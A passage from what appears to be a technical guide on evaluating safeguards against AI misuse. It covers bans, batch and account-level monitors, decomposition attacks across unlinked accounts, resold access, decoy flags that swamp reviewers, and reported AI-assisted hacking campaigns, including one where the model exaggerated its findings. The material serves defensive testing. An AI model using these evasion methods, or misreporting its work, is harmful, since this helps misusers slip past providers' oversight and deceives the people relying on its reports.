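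A second red team estimates how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. Experts then adjust this estimate for illegal methods the team can't use, such as buying stolen documents. The company needs to repeat this evaluation only when the identity checks change, though it should probably check black-market prices more often.

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in 60 hours and would have been banned 12 times. If the second team needs three hours to replace an account, the adjusted time is 96 hours. An attacker who can buy 12 accounts in advance avoids the extra 36 hours, so the result should also include the cost of the accounts, which is $240 at $20 each.

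Pellbrook could use the main evaluation to check its unrecorded assumption that more than 1 in 16 tries raises a flag. If 1,000 tries with bans off produce 100 flags, the rate is 10%, with a margin of about two percentage points. That supports the assumption for this tester. A more careful tester might raise flags on only 3% of tries. All 20,000 tries would use up 120 accounts and cost $2,400, less than half of the attacker's $5,000. Pellbrook should therefore reward some testers for staying unnoticed and base its claim on the lowest flag rate any of them achieves, not the average.

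The company can also apply its ban rule to the log of a test run without bans, to see when the rule would have closed each account. This takes almost no extra work and shows how the result changes with a threshold of five, ten or twenty flags. However, it assumes that the attacker would have behaved the same way with bans on.

A short live test is still necessary, because the ban system may not work as designed. Suppose the service with the ten-flag rule counts flags only once a night. Every account then gets its full 50 queries on the first day instead of about 20, so the search of 500,000 queries needs 10,000 accounts instead of 25,000.

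### Monitoring traffic in batches

AISI's main recommendation after its attack was batch monitoring, which examines many requests together, often from many accounts, for patterns that no single request reveals. A jailbreak search may consist of thousands of slight variations on one prompt, while a distillation campaign may consist of different questions that all target the same skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless alone but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In one campaign, Anthropic also noticed synchronised timing and shared payment methods.

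*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a batch monitor that groups requests by meaning, whichever account sent them. When a group reaches five requests, a language model reads a sample of them and decides whether together they look like an attack. If so, the service refuses every later request in that group. The monitor cut the success rate of AISI's attack program from 77% to 0% and that of another automated attack from 80% to 9%. However, attacks adapted to the monitor still succeeded up to 100% of the time.

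Those results are less bleak for defenders than the last figure suggests. The experiments included no bans and gave the attacker up to 250,000 queries for each harmful request. For one of the adapted attacks, the team also assumed, as a worst case, that the attacker knew the monitor's settings. We don't know how many accounts the adapted attacks would have lost on a real service, but the number could be large. Still, any list of safeguards that includes "batch monitoring stops automated searches" should specify which searches it stops.

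False alarms happen mainly because ordinary people also send similar requests. A homework deadline brings hundreds of versions of one question, and a company's software may send the same template all day. Refusing a whole group of requests can block every innocent user who asks about the same topic. Sabolić and colleagues found that attackers can cause such blocks on purpose.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured this problem on real chat traffic. Each week, Khilar's monitor summarises what every account asks about and compares it with the previous month's traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that have shifted in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group stands out more than the most unusual groups of past weeks. Khilar added simulated distillation campaigns, each spread over 50 accounts, to 17 weeks of traffic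 that had not been used to design the monitor. Three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost none.

Nearly all the accounts in an alarm were part of the campaign, but in the earlier tests one version identified only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. An alarm therefore gives a human reviewer a good starting point, but it misses too many accounts to be a good basis for banning a whole network. Reviewers also need to rule out innocent explanations. When Khilar simulated a harmless customer testing the model from three or ten accounts, the same version raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as for distillation.

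Attackers can disguise a campaign, but this makes it less effective. In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that evaded every detector improved the attacker's model by at most 42% as much as an undisguised one. Reporting this comparison is useful because it shows how much a monitor limits attackers even when it fails to detect them. The result comes from one small model and one mathematics test, though, and disguise could hinder a jailbreak search much more or much less.

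The attacker's share of accounts may matter more than the disguise. In the weeks Khilar tested, the campaign made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. At 2.5% or less, no version combined good detection with an acceptable number of false alarms. Real campaigns are probably far below that level. The nearly 5,000 accounts in one of Alibaba's pools would equal 0.04% of the accounts Anthropic banned in half a year, and an even smaller share of all its accounts. A provider could divide its traffic into smaller groups so that a campaign makes up a larger share of one group, but a 2% false alarm rate across 1,000 groups means 20 false alarms a week.

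A test of a batch monitor should add authorised campaigns to real traffic at several realistic shares, such as 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% of accounts, and report detection for each. It should also include harmless customers who behave alike. It has to cover many weeks, because results from the same week are not independent. Khilar had one set of 960 tests without a false alarm. By the rule of three, this would put the false-alarm rate below about 0.3% if the tests were independent. But they came from only 24 different weeks, so the data only support an upper limit of about 12%.

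A provider also needs to protect the traffic history that the monitor uses to learn what is normal. When Khilar let a slowly growing campaign into that history, the most robust version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older traffic for comparison.

Providers already use information that Khilar's monitor lacked, such as payment and network records. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together. It also requires some users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. After Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In an earlier case, a single reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once.

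A lone attacker can't build a network like that but may be able to rent access to one, because these resellers serve many customers. A company that relies on bans should therefore compare the price of a new account with what a reseller charges for access, and use the lower figure in its calculation.

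## Testing account-level monitors against divided work

Bans and batch monitors work best when an attack produces something suspicious to count. An attack split into separate requests may not, because each request can be one that the service is right to answer. Suppose a harmful program needs five functions, and 1,000 ordinary programmers ask for each function every week. A monitor that evaluates each request alone can either answer everyone who asks for a function or refuse them all, which stops one attacker but also turns away 1,000 honest users. A better classifier doesn't help, because the attacker's request can be identical to an honest user's.

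*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. Before a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he hadn't asked how to build a bomb.

A stateful monitor can detect that one account has requested all five functions. This helps only if the monitor links the right requests and few honest users need the same combination.

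### What a user's history adds

To test such a monitor, researchers need questions that a strong model refuses when asked directly and that an attacker's own weaker model can't answer. Existing questions were unsuitable. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of those in WMDP, a common multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, so an attacker would have no reason to divide them.

Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, then filtered 4,800 candidates. They kept a question if several strong models with few restrictions agreed on the answer (4,042 questions), a safety-trained Claude model refused it (1,227), and two weaker open models usually got it wrong. That left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, though an appendix describes three rounds totaling 7,500 candidates. They used agreement between models in place of checking the answers,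 so a few of the 50 answers may be wrong.

When asked directly, GPT-5 got about 1% of these questions right, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak open model divided each question, sent the pieces to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the score rose to about 50%. The weak model alone did little better than guessing. But the benefit depends on the attacker's own model. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help. A monitor on GPT-5 can't prevent harm that an attacker could do with an open model.

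The researchers measured detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged as the threshold changes. AUC equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is the measure Sheta and Masoudi used. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

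Llama Guard, a small open classifier, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of divided questions. After training on a fifth of the prompts from each kind of attack, it reached 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless prompts in this test were pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting that a question had been divided.

Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of single prompts. Their monitor scores every prompt, keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones, and gives them to a language model that decides whether the user is harmful. With Llama 3 70B, a larger model, as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A user's history therefore helps much more when the judge is good at connecting separate requests.

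An AUC of 0.86 may still be too low for automatic bans. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of harmful users and flags 5% of harmless ones, on a service where one user in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 users, the monitor flags 80 harmful users and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. The monitor may still be good enough to choose cases for a more careful check.

Harmless traffic weakens the signal further. If a monitor reads only the last 30 prompts, it misses a harmful prompt once 30 others have followed. Keeping the most suspicious prompts avoids this. In one comparison, the researchers set each monitor to catch 90% of harmful cases. When one prompt in ten was harmful, 16% of the flags from single-prompt scoring were correct, compared with 19% from the user-level monitor. When one in 1,000 was harmful, 0.3% and 14% were correct. The paper's table labels the share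 of flags that were wrong as "FPR", which readers could mistake for the share of harmless users flagged.

Oddly, the user-level monitor's figure hardly fell even when only one prompt in 4,000 was harmful. If the histories were no longer than the 400 prompts used in the main test, most harmful users would have sent no harmful prompts. Some of the monitor's apparent robustness may therefore reflect how many harmful users the test contained.

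Padding also slows the attacker down. On Pellbrook's service, hiding each of 40 requests among 99 harmless ones would take 4,000 requests, or 20 days on one account at 200 requests a day. A rate limit that does little against a jailbreak search can therefore help against padding, but only if the attacker stays on one account.

The benchmark assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one person, even across sessions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rotate accounts, but argue that this takes work and may create patterns the provider can detect. They also cite a spying campaign whose operators used Claude to break into other organisations' systems, dividing the work into many requests that each looked plausible. Anthropic countered it partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved. The case is fair evidence that account-level monitoring can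 work against some serious attackers, though it doesn't show how many attackers divided their work more carefully.

### Looking for one project across many accounts

A monitor can also try to connect accounts by what they ask. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Like the batch monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested, it groups similar requests from all accounts and has a language model read the suspicious groups. An ordinary monitor scores each request first, and few requests need to go to the language model, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

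The team tested it on hacking exercises divided among several agents, each of which saw only a small part. At modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed in one conversation but only about 20% of the divided ones.

With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of divided campaigns while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% while refusing 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both while refusing about 1.5%. At that rate, a monitor would refuse about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. A large service has far more than 100 harmless conversations per attack, so its operator would need a much lower refusal rate and should expect a smaller gain from the new monitor.

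Six testers who could see the monitor's internal scores then attacked it for two months under 1,159 user IDs. They found ways to delay its second reading. Ambiguous old examples also stayed in its memory long enough to cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, which it wasn't designed to do, because testers reused similar material after switching accounts.

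But the harmless conversations in the main test were ordinary coding and web tasks. Few of those users would have asked for the same pieces as the attackers, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. A harder test would include honest users who need the same help.

### Linked accounts and shared answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, examines that harder test. It distinguishes a "linkable group", requests that the provider can connect through accounts, payment, timing or other records, from an "access coalition", requests whose answers reach the same person or group.

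There can be more linkable groups than access coalitions, or fewer. If one attacker uses five accounts that the provider can't link, there are five linkable groups but one access coalition. A business with 50 employees on one account is one linkable group, even if the employees never share answers.

Suppose three unlinked accounts each ask for a different piece of a harmful program. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one attacker, and only the attacker would end up with the whole program. If the requests, times and account records are identical in both cases, the model's replies and internal activations would be too, so a monitor that relies on any of these has to treat both cases the same way. To distinguish them, the provider needs other evidence about who receives the answers.

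Real services may do better than this example suggests, because attackers may make mistakes such as reusing wording, paying for several accounts with one card or sending requests at revealing times. Sun and colleagues allow a monitor to use all such clues, but their results concern attackers who leave no clues that distinguish them from honest users.

### How much a perfect monitor could stop

Sun and colleagues proved two limits on an ideal monitor. This monitor has unlimited computing power and access to every request and account link so far, and it can identify exactly which piece of a harmful task each request would supply. It lacks only information about who combines the answers.

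The first theorem gives the attacker one try at each piece. For each task, count the harmless requests for its least requested piece, then add these counts across all tasks to get D. If the monitor may block B harmless requests per campaign on average, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee on every task is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

Suppose one task's least requested piece matches 20 harmless requests and another's matches 30, so D is 50. A monitor allowed to block ten harmless requests can cut attack success to 80% by blocking both pieces for everybody in a random 20% of campaigns and blocking nothing in the rest.

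The result depends on several conditions:

- The attacker fixes every request, its order and its account in advance.
- The listed pieces are the only way to complete each task.
- No request counts toward more than one piece or task.
- The monitor knows which piece of each task honest users request least, or at least the relative numbers.
- Given everything the service can see, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece.

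The result depends mostly on the last condition. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from the harmless ones, a monitor that blocks the attacker's request 20% of the time must also block each harmless one 20% of the time. Blocking any one piece of a task stops it, so the choice that disrupts honest users least is to block the piece that the fewest of them need.

The second theorem allows retries. Let β be the share of harmless requests blocked, including repeated ones, and R the maximum number of tries at each piece. Let d be the share of harmless jobs that need the least requested piece of a task, added across all tasks. A job here is one user's attempt to get one piece, with any retries. The lowest achievable attack success rate is then

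max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]))

The conditions about separate requests and known shares still apply. Harmless jobs must also arrive at a steady long-run rate, and honest users must retry until they get an answer or have been refused R times. At every stage, including after a refusal, swapping an attacker with an honest user who wants the same piece must not change anything the service observes.

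If d = 0.25 and the service will block 1% of harmless requests, attackers with one try succeed 96% of the time against even the best possible monitor (1 − 0.01/0.25). With five tries, the denominator becomes 0.25 × (5 − 4 × 0.01) = 1.24, and their success rate rises to 99.2% (1 − 0.01/1.24).

A monitor must refuse five times to stop an attacker who tries five times, and an honest user who wants the same piece also gets five refusals. The monitor therefore uses up its allowance sooner.

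Much of this effect comes from how the service counts harm to honest users. Sun and colleagues give another formula that counts a user once, and only if every try fails. If f is the share of harmless jobs that never get an answer, the limit is 1 − f/d, regardless of the number of tries. At f = 1%, attack success stays at 96%. In the five-try example above, blocking 1% of requests leaves only about 0.2% of harmless jobs without an answer. A company should decide whether it wants to limit refusals or the number of people it fails to help. Attackers in this example nearly always succeed under either measure.

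Retries also let attackers learn which kinds of request get through, while the provider doesn't learn whether a refusal was correct. Suppose a task has four pieces, and each try at a piece, using the attacker's best approach, has an independent 70% chance of success. One try at each piece completes the task 24% of the time. Allowing two tries per piece raises this to 69%, and allowing five raises it to 99%. An attack is harder when it needs more pieces, but a few retries can cancel the added difficulty.

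### The test on 91 tasks

To see how real monitors compare with these limits, Sun and colleagues built a set of programming tasks with harmful aims and ran them only in an isolated environment. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it as a whole and a smaller model without safeguards failed at it alone. The target service also had to answer every piece separately, and the combined program had to pass automated tests. Of 491 tasks screened, 262 qualified.

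For each piece, the researchers then wrote harmless requests that needed the same working code. They kept the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten matches. These tasks have 365 pieces and 11,393 matched harmless requests. Another 1.5 million ordinary requests served as background traffic. A monitor met the study's limits if it blocked at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of the background traffic.

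They compared ten policies, including no defence at all and one with special access to the exact list of pieces. The eight others were working monitors, including an adaptation of the 2026 monitor that groups requests across accounts. On the main test tasks, with one try per piece, they got these results:

| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked | Met both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
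| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Four monitors that blocked almost none of the relevant requests | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Language model reading a summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | Yes |
| Classifier based on words and characters | 94.6% | 1.32% | No |
| Language model comparing requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | No |
| Monitor matching requests to the 365 known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | No |
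| Exact knowledge of every piece, with all accounts combined | 0% | 22.3% | No |

The last policy stopped every attack by treating all users as one possible attacker, so it also blocked more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. When it tracked each account separately, it blocked none of those harmless requests, but attackers who used a new account for each request always succeeded.

Five of eight scoring methods distinguished relevant requests from background traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, but they couldn't tell an attacker's request from an honest one for the same code. Several seemed able to at first because every matched harmless request began with the same 162 characters, left over from how the researchers generated them. After the researchers removed this text, their AUC on this comparison fell to about 0.5. Anyone who builds a similar test should check for such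 leftovers before concluding that a monitor detects intent.

The monitors that stayed within the limits did no better on new kinds of task. The monitor that summarised related requests cut attack success to 2.5%, but it did so by blocking 65% of the matched harmless requests. When each piece had many honest users, attacks against every monitor that met the limits succeeded at least 99% of the time after one try and 100% after two.

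With only one matched harmless request per attack request, the best result within the limits was much lower, at about 40% after one try and 84% after five. The approach is therefore more promising for pieces that few honest people need. A company could start by measuring how often ordinary users ask for each piece of the tasks that worry it most.

Two features of the experiment limit what these figures can predict about commercial services. Four of the monitors relied on a language model with only two billion parameters, and a better one might recognise more pieces. More importantly, the researchers rotated the attacker's role evenly among matching requests, so that the text could not reveal who the attacker was. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the theorems' main condition holds, but not how often it holds in real traffic. Some testers in the 2026 study reused material across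 accounts, which suggests that the condition sometimes fails.

### When honest users are easy to recognise

Defenders do much better if honest users keep returning through recognisable accounts while attackers arrive through new ones. A monitor can then answer known users and, for each harmful task, block newcomers who ask for one necessary piece. In the most favourable arrangement Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every one-try attack while blocking only about 0.8% of matched harmless requests. If every honest user also arrived through a new account, the same protection would block 17.5% of those requests.

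Most services probably fall between these cases. The researchers tried 800 random arrangements, allowing the monitor to block 1% of matched requests. Attack success was typically about 80%, with most results between 36% and 91%. A business service whose customers stay for years may be close to the favourable case, but a free chat service that gains thousands of users a day probably isn't.

Retries also weaken the advantage. In the most favourable arrangement, attack success rose from zero to 37% with two tries and to 92% with sixteen, under the same 1% cap on blocked requests. As before, much of this increase comes from counting repeated refusals of the same honest newcomer. A service that counted each person once could keep refusing newcomers without exceeding the cap. But attackers can also open accounts early and wait until they no longer look new, so a company that relies on account age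 assumes that attackers won't plan ahead.

### What another account costs

A jailbreak search may use up thousands of accounts, but a divided task may need only a few. The 91 tasks have four pieces each on average. The University of Cambridge puts the average US price of a phone verification at $0.26, so a separate account for each of four pieces would cost about a dollar. Even 40 accounts at $20 each would cost only $800. Making accounts somewhat more expensive can make a large search unaffordable while barely affecting someone who divides a small project.

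Prices vary by platform as well as by country. The Cambridge researchers found average prices of $0.08 for Meta, $0.11 for LinkedIn and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Australia averaged $3.24 across platforms, and the researchers attribute high prices there and in Japan to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Such rules seem to make fake accounts more expensive, but a few dollars won't stop most attackers with a serious project. Sellers can also spread the cost of one SIM card across hundreds of platforms.

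*Mapping the online manipulation economy* tracks verification by text message, which proves only that somebody controls a phone number. Accounts that have passed stricter checks are on sale too. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes one shop offering TikTok accounts that had passed China's real-name check and another selling Google advertising accounts with extra trust for £5 to €300. These examples show that accounts with completed identity checks can be for sale, but they don't show what a verified AI account costs, because none of them are AI accounts.

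An attacker could rent access from resellers known as relays, which pass customers' requests to American AI models through accounts the relays control. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, a post on a security vendor's blog, Lenhard (2026) found median discounts of more than 94% at the ten cheapest relays. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard describes this as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, which seems to mix the two currencies. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the package costs roughly $60, or 2 cents per dollar of credit.

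Relays are especially difficult for account-level monitors because an account may no longer correspond to one person. A relay may spread one customer's requests across many accounts, so a monitor could miss a divided project. It may also send many customers' requests through one account, so a monitor could combine innocent, unrelated requests into an apparent attack.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that networks of fraudulent accounts had tried to copy Claude's abilities, using about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. At $0.26 each, phone checks for all those accounts would have cost about $6,200. Bans had a limited effect on these networks. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic explained (The Hacker News, 2026).

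A later case shows how hard it can be to tell who receives an answer. According to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Anthropic said that Moonshot AI had secretly forwarded requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. The requests would have looked ordinary because real users wrote them, but Moonshot could collect all the answers. Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges from May to July 2026.

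### What better evidence would cost honest users

Sun and colleagues suggest three ways around their limits: linking accounts more reliably, making new identities harder to create, and controlling what people can do with the answers. All three put some burden on honest users.

To link accounts reliably, an AI provider could use identity documents, payment records or a person's reputation on the service. Brown and colleagues point out that banks already have to verify their customers, so a provider might use payment details to find out who is behind an account. This would make it harder for one person to appear as five. It wouldn't stop five people who each pass the check honestly and then share answers, or one person who pays four others for the use of their accounts.

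Linking also requires the provider to keep a longer record of what each person asks. People ask AI systems about their health, legal troubles and employers, and a leak would do more damage if it connected those questions to a passport. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let someone prove that they hold a valid identity without revealing their name. But the service would still need to recognise that person across requests to connect the parts of a divided project, so it could still build up a detailed history under a pseudonym.

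Identity checks can exclude honest users without raising the false block rate. Suppose a service requires an identity document, and 5% of its honest users don't have one or won't share it. They leave before sending a request, so the false block rate doesn't include them. A company could report that it blocks under 1% of harmless requests while excluding 5% of honest users at registration. It should report both figures. Strict checks may also push some of those people to relays, where the provider knows even less about who they are.

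A provider could make new identities harder to obtain by requiring a deposit, imposing a waiting period or setting a low limit on new accounts. A refundable $100 deposit would add $400 to the cost of a project divided among four accounts if the provider found misuse and kept the money; otherwise, the attacker would get it back. Honest users with little money would be the most likely to stay away. A two-week wait would delay every new customer, including those with urgent problems, while a patient attacker could start the wait on many accounts at once.

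A provider that controls how its answers are used doesn't need to identify every group of people who share them. For example, it could run security software for a customer inside the provider's own isolated environment, and only against systems the customer has proved they own. An attacker who collected all the pieces would then gain less, because they couldn't run them against somebody else. But honest customers couldn't easily adapt the software or use it offline. This remedy also suits actions better than information, because the provider can't control where an explanation goes once someone has read it.

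Governments could also try to raise the price of accounts. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the United States already has the legal tools to pursue resellers. Fewer resellers would probably mean higher prices, but a provider shouldn't rely on this until prices rise.

### Testing Pellbrook's stateful monitor

Pellbrook's list omits the assumption that an attacker can't complete the project using only requests that the classifier allows. Its safety claim assumes that an attacker needs either a universal jailbreak or a verified research account to get the 40 harmful answers. An attacker may need neither if decomposition lets them assemble those answers from replies that Pellbrook gives to everybody.

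Pellbrook could test this by giving authorised testers a capable open model and asking them to produce the 40 answers without jailbreaking the service. Experts should check the finished answers, because a collection of relevant facts may still be useless. If the testers fail, Pellbrook has some support for the missing assumption, at least for people with their skills using that model. If they succeed, the claim depends on the stateful monitor, which may be the only safeguard that can detect the project.

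The next step is to run the same successful projects on different numbers of unlinked accounts. Suppose Pellbrook gets these invented results:

| Accounts per project | Projects stopped | Added account cost | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 of 50 (90%) | $0 | None |
| 4 | 28 of 50 (56%) | $60 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 9 of 50 (18%) | $180 | 5 hours |
| 40 | 1 of 50 (2%) | $780 | 2 days |

Pellbrook assumed that dividing the project would add at least two weeks. Using 40 accounts adds only two days, and ten are enough to get past the monitor most of the time. The 90% detection rate on one account is accurate, but it applies only to attackers who don't spend another $180.

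The test also needs honest users who ask for the same pieces. Without them, Pellbrook could make every row of the table look better by refusing the pieces to everyone. Some honest users should return on old accounts and others arrive on new ones, in about the same proportions as Pellbrook's real customers. Testers should let both attackers and honest users retry after a refusal, then report how many requests the monitor blocked and how many people never got an answer.

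Finally, the testers should repeat the one-account test with increasing amounts of harmless traffic, and the ten-account test with accounts bought through a relay if Pellbrook can do so lawfully. Sun and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming success for a stateful monitor specify which requests it combines, why those requests are likely to share a recipient, what happens after a block, and what resources an attacker needs for a new identity or another try. Pellbrook would currently have to report that its monitor combines requests from one account, and that avoiding it takes $180 and five hours.

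## Testing whether defenders react in time

A monitor can flag a harmful project correctly and still be too late to stop it. Many safeguards answer the attacker's requests first and act afterwards, when somebody reads the flag, closes the account or retrains the classifier. They prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to act < time the attacker needs

Time to notice runs from the first harmful request to the first flag. Time to act runs from that flag until the attacker can no longer get answers. It includes the wait for a reviewer, the decision, and any delay before a ban reaches programs that are already running. The attacker's time runs from the first harmful request until they have everything they need from the service. If they then need a month of laboratory work, the police have longer to intervene, but a ban no longer helps.

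Some services save money by having a monitor read only a random sample of requests. If it reads 2% of them, it has a 95% chance of reading at least one harmful request by the time an attacker has sent about 150 of them. A person who sends one a minute reaches 150 in two and a half hours, and a program that sends one a second reaches it in two and a half minutes. Speed doesn't weaken the sampling itself, since both have sent the same number of requests. But if the company then needs an hour to act, the person sends 60 more requests and the program sends 3,600. A project of only 40 requests has a 45% chance of never being sampled, at any speed.

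Offline review that checks the day's traffic once a night can delay detection by up to 24 hours, and it can't interrupt a project that starts and finishes between two runs.

The response time for a ban lasts until the attacker's last account is closed. If an investigator needs two hours to find each of ten accounts, one after another, the last stays open for 20 hours. Patches usually take longest. Anthropic's fix for the reported Fable 5 jailbreak came 18 days after the export controls, and the model stayed suspended in the meantime. A developer can suspend a model quickly when a patch isn't ready, but this also blocks every honest user.

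### Why review queues fall behind

A hypothetical service handles ten million messages a day and flags 0.1% of them, or 10,000, for human review. If the team clears 2,000 flags a day, the backlog grows by 8,000 a day and reaches 56,000 after a week. If reviewers work in order of arrival, a new flag then waits 28 days (56,000 / 2,000).

With F flags and C completed reviews a day, the wait after d days is d × (F/C − 1) days. The wait grows while F is larger than C, so a fixed promise such as "review within three days" fails on the first day here. If the service deletes its records after 30 days, as Pellbrook's stateful monitor does, the records for flags that arrive from the eighth day onwards will be deleted before anyone reviews them.

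Extra flags lengthen the wait whether or not anyone intends harm:

| Flags a day | Possible cause | Backlog after a week | Wait for a new flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Normal traffic | 56,000 | 28 days |
| 12,000 | A news story prompts harmless questions | 70,000 | 35 days |
| 15,000 | An attacker adds 5,000 decoys | 91,000 | 45.5 days |

The cost of those decoys depends on the ban rule. If Pellbrook automatically bans an account after five flags, 5,000 flags a day use up 1,000 accounts, which cost $20,000 a day. If a reviewer has to approve each ban, accounts stay open until the review, so 25 accounts sending 200 requests a day each can send all the decoys for a single payment of $500. Requiring human approval to protect honest users from mistaken bans can therefore make it much cheaper to overload the reviewers.

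A team that normally keeps up can still fall behind for weeks. If it receives 1,900 flags a day and can review 2,000, one day with 4,000 extra flags creates a wait of about two days. The team has only 100 spare reviews a day, so it needs about 40 days to clear the backlog.

Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem, but at four minutes per review, 2,000 reviews take 17 people working eight hours each, and 10,000 take 83. Grouping flags by account is cheaper, because it turns the 5,000 decoys into 25 cases. Reading the most serious flags first also helps, but it adds the assumption that a dangerous project produces serious-looking flags, which may not be true if the project is split into pieces.

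### How fast recent attacks have moved

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign whose operators divided their work into plausible requests to Claude. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

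The attackers worked much faster than that. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Extracting and sorting a victim's database took two to six hours, with at most 20 minutes of human effort. At its peak, the campaign ran several operations per second.

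An account that stayed open for all ten days could have repeated the four-hour sequence 60 times. The real number was probably much lower, since Anthropic closed accounts throughout. Claude also slowed the attackers by exaggerating its findings and reporting login details that didn't work. Anthropic didn't publish the date of the first request, so outsiders can't calculate how long Anthropic took to notice the attack. But it attributes the detection to the attack's "sustained nature", which suggests a shorter campaign might have finished unnoticed.

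By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting an intruder who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An attack that fast could start overnight and be over before a reviewer came in the next morning. Anthropic also reported that other criminals copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

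Some of these attackers also stayed unnoticed for a long time. They stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, so their activity appeared under the customers' names. One stolen key supported attacks on other organisations for roughly three weeks, long enough for 168 consecutive three-hour break-ins. A lone activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Cancelling a key takes seconds, but it also cuts off the customer who owns it.

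Even a fast response may not delay an attacker for long. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. A defender who takes a day to write a new detection rule gains little if the attacker gets around it in an hour.

Evidence from outside the AI companies changed quickly during 2026. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), about attacks it had seen since September. The NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies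 tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools built for authorised testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

The security company CrowdStrike described one such attack at a conference that month. The attacker told an AI agent to find a way into a named healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave it almost no other instructions. The agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes.

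The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. This fits the reaction-time condition, because much of that practice works in advance. If the owner of a system has already fixed a flaw, nobody has to respond within 90 minutes to protect it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's warning that attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that "might once have gone unnoticed for years". Owners who relied on nobody looking for such keys were also making an assumption about attacker effort.

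But the NCSC's view covers only the attacks it knows about, and many organisations don't follow good practice. The agency also finds current attacks easy to detect because they generate so much activity, but warns that future tools may be stealthier. An AI company can't monitor or ban attackers who run open models on their own machines, so the victims have to do much of the reacting.

### Attackers who save their best jailbreaks

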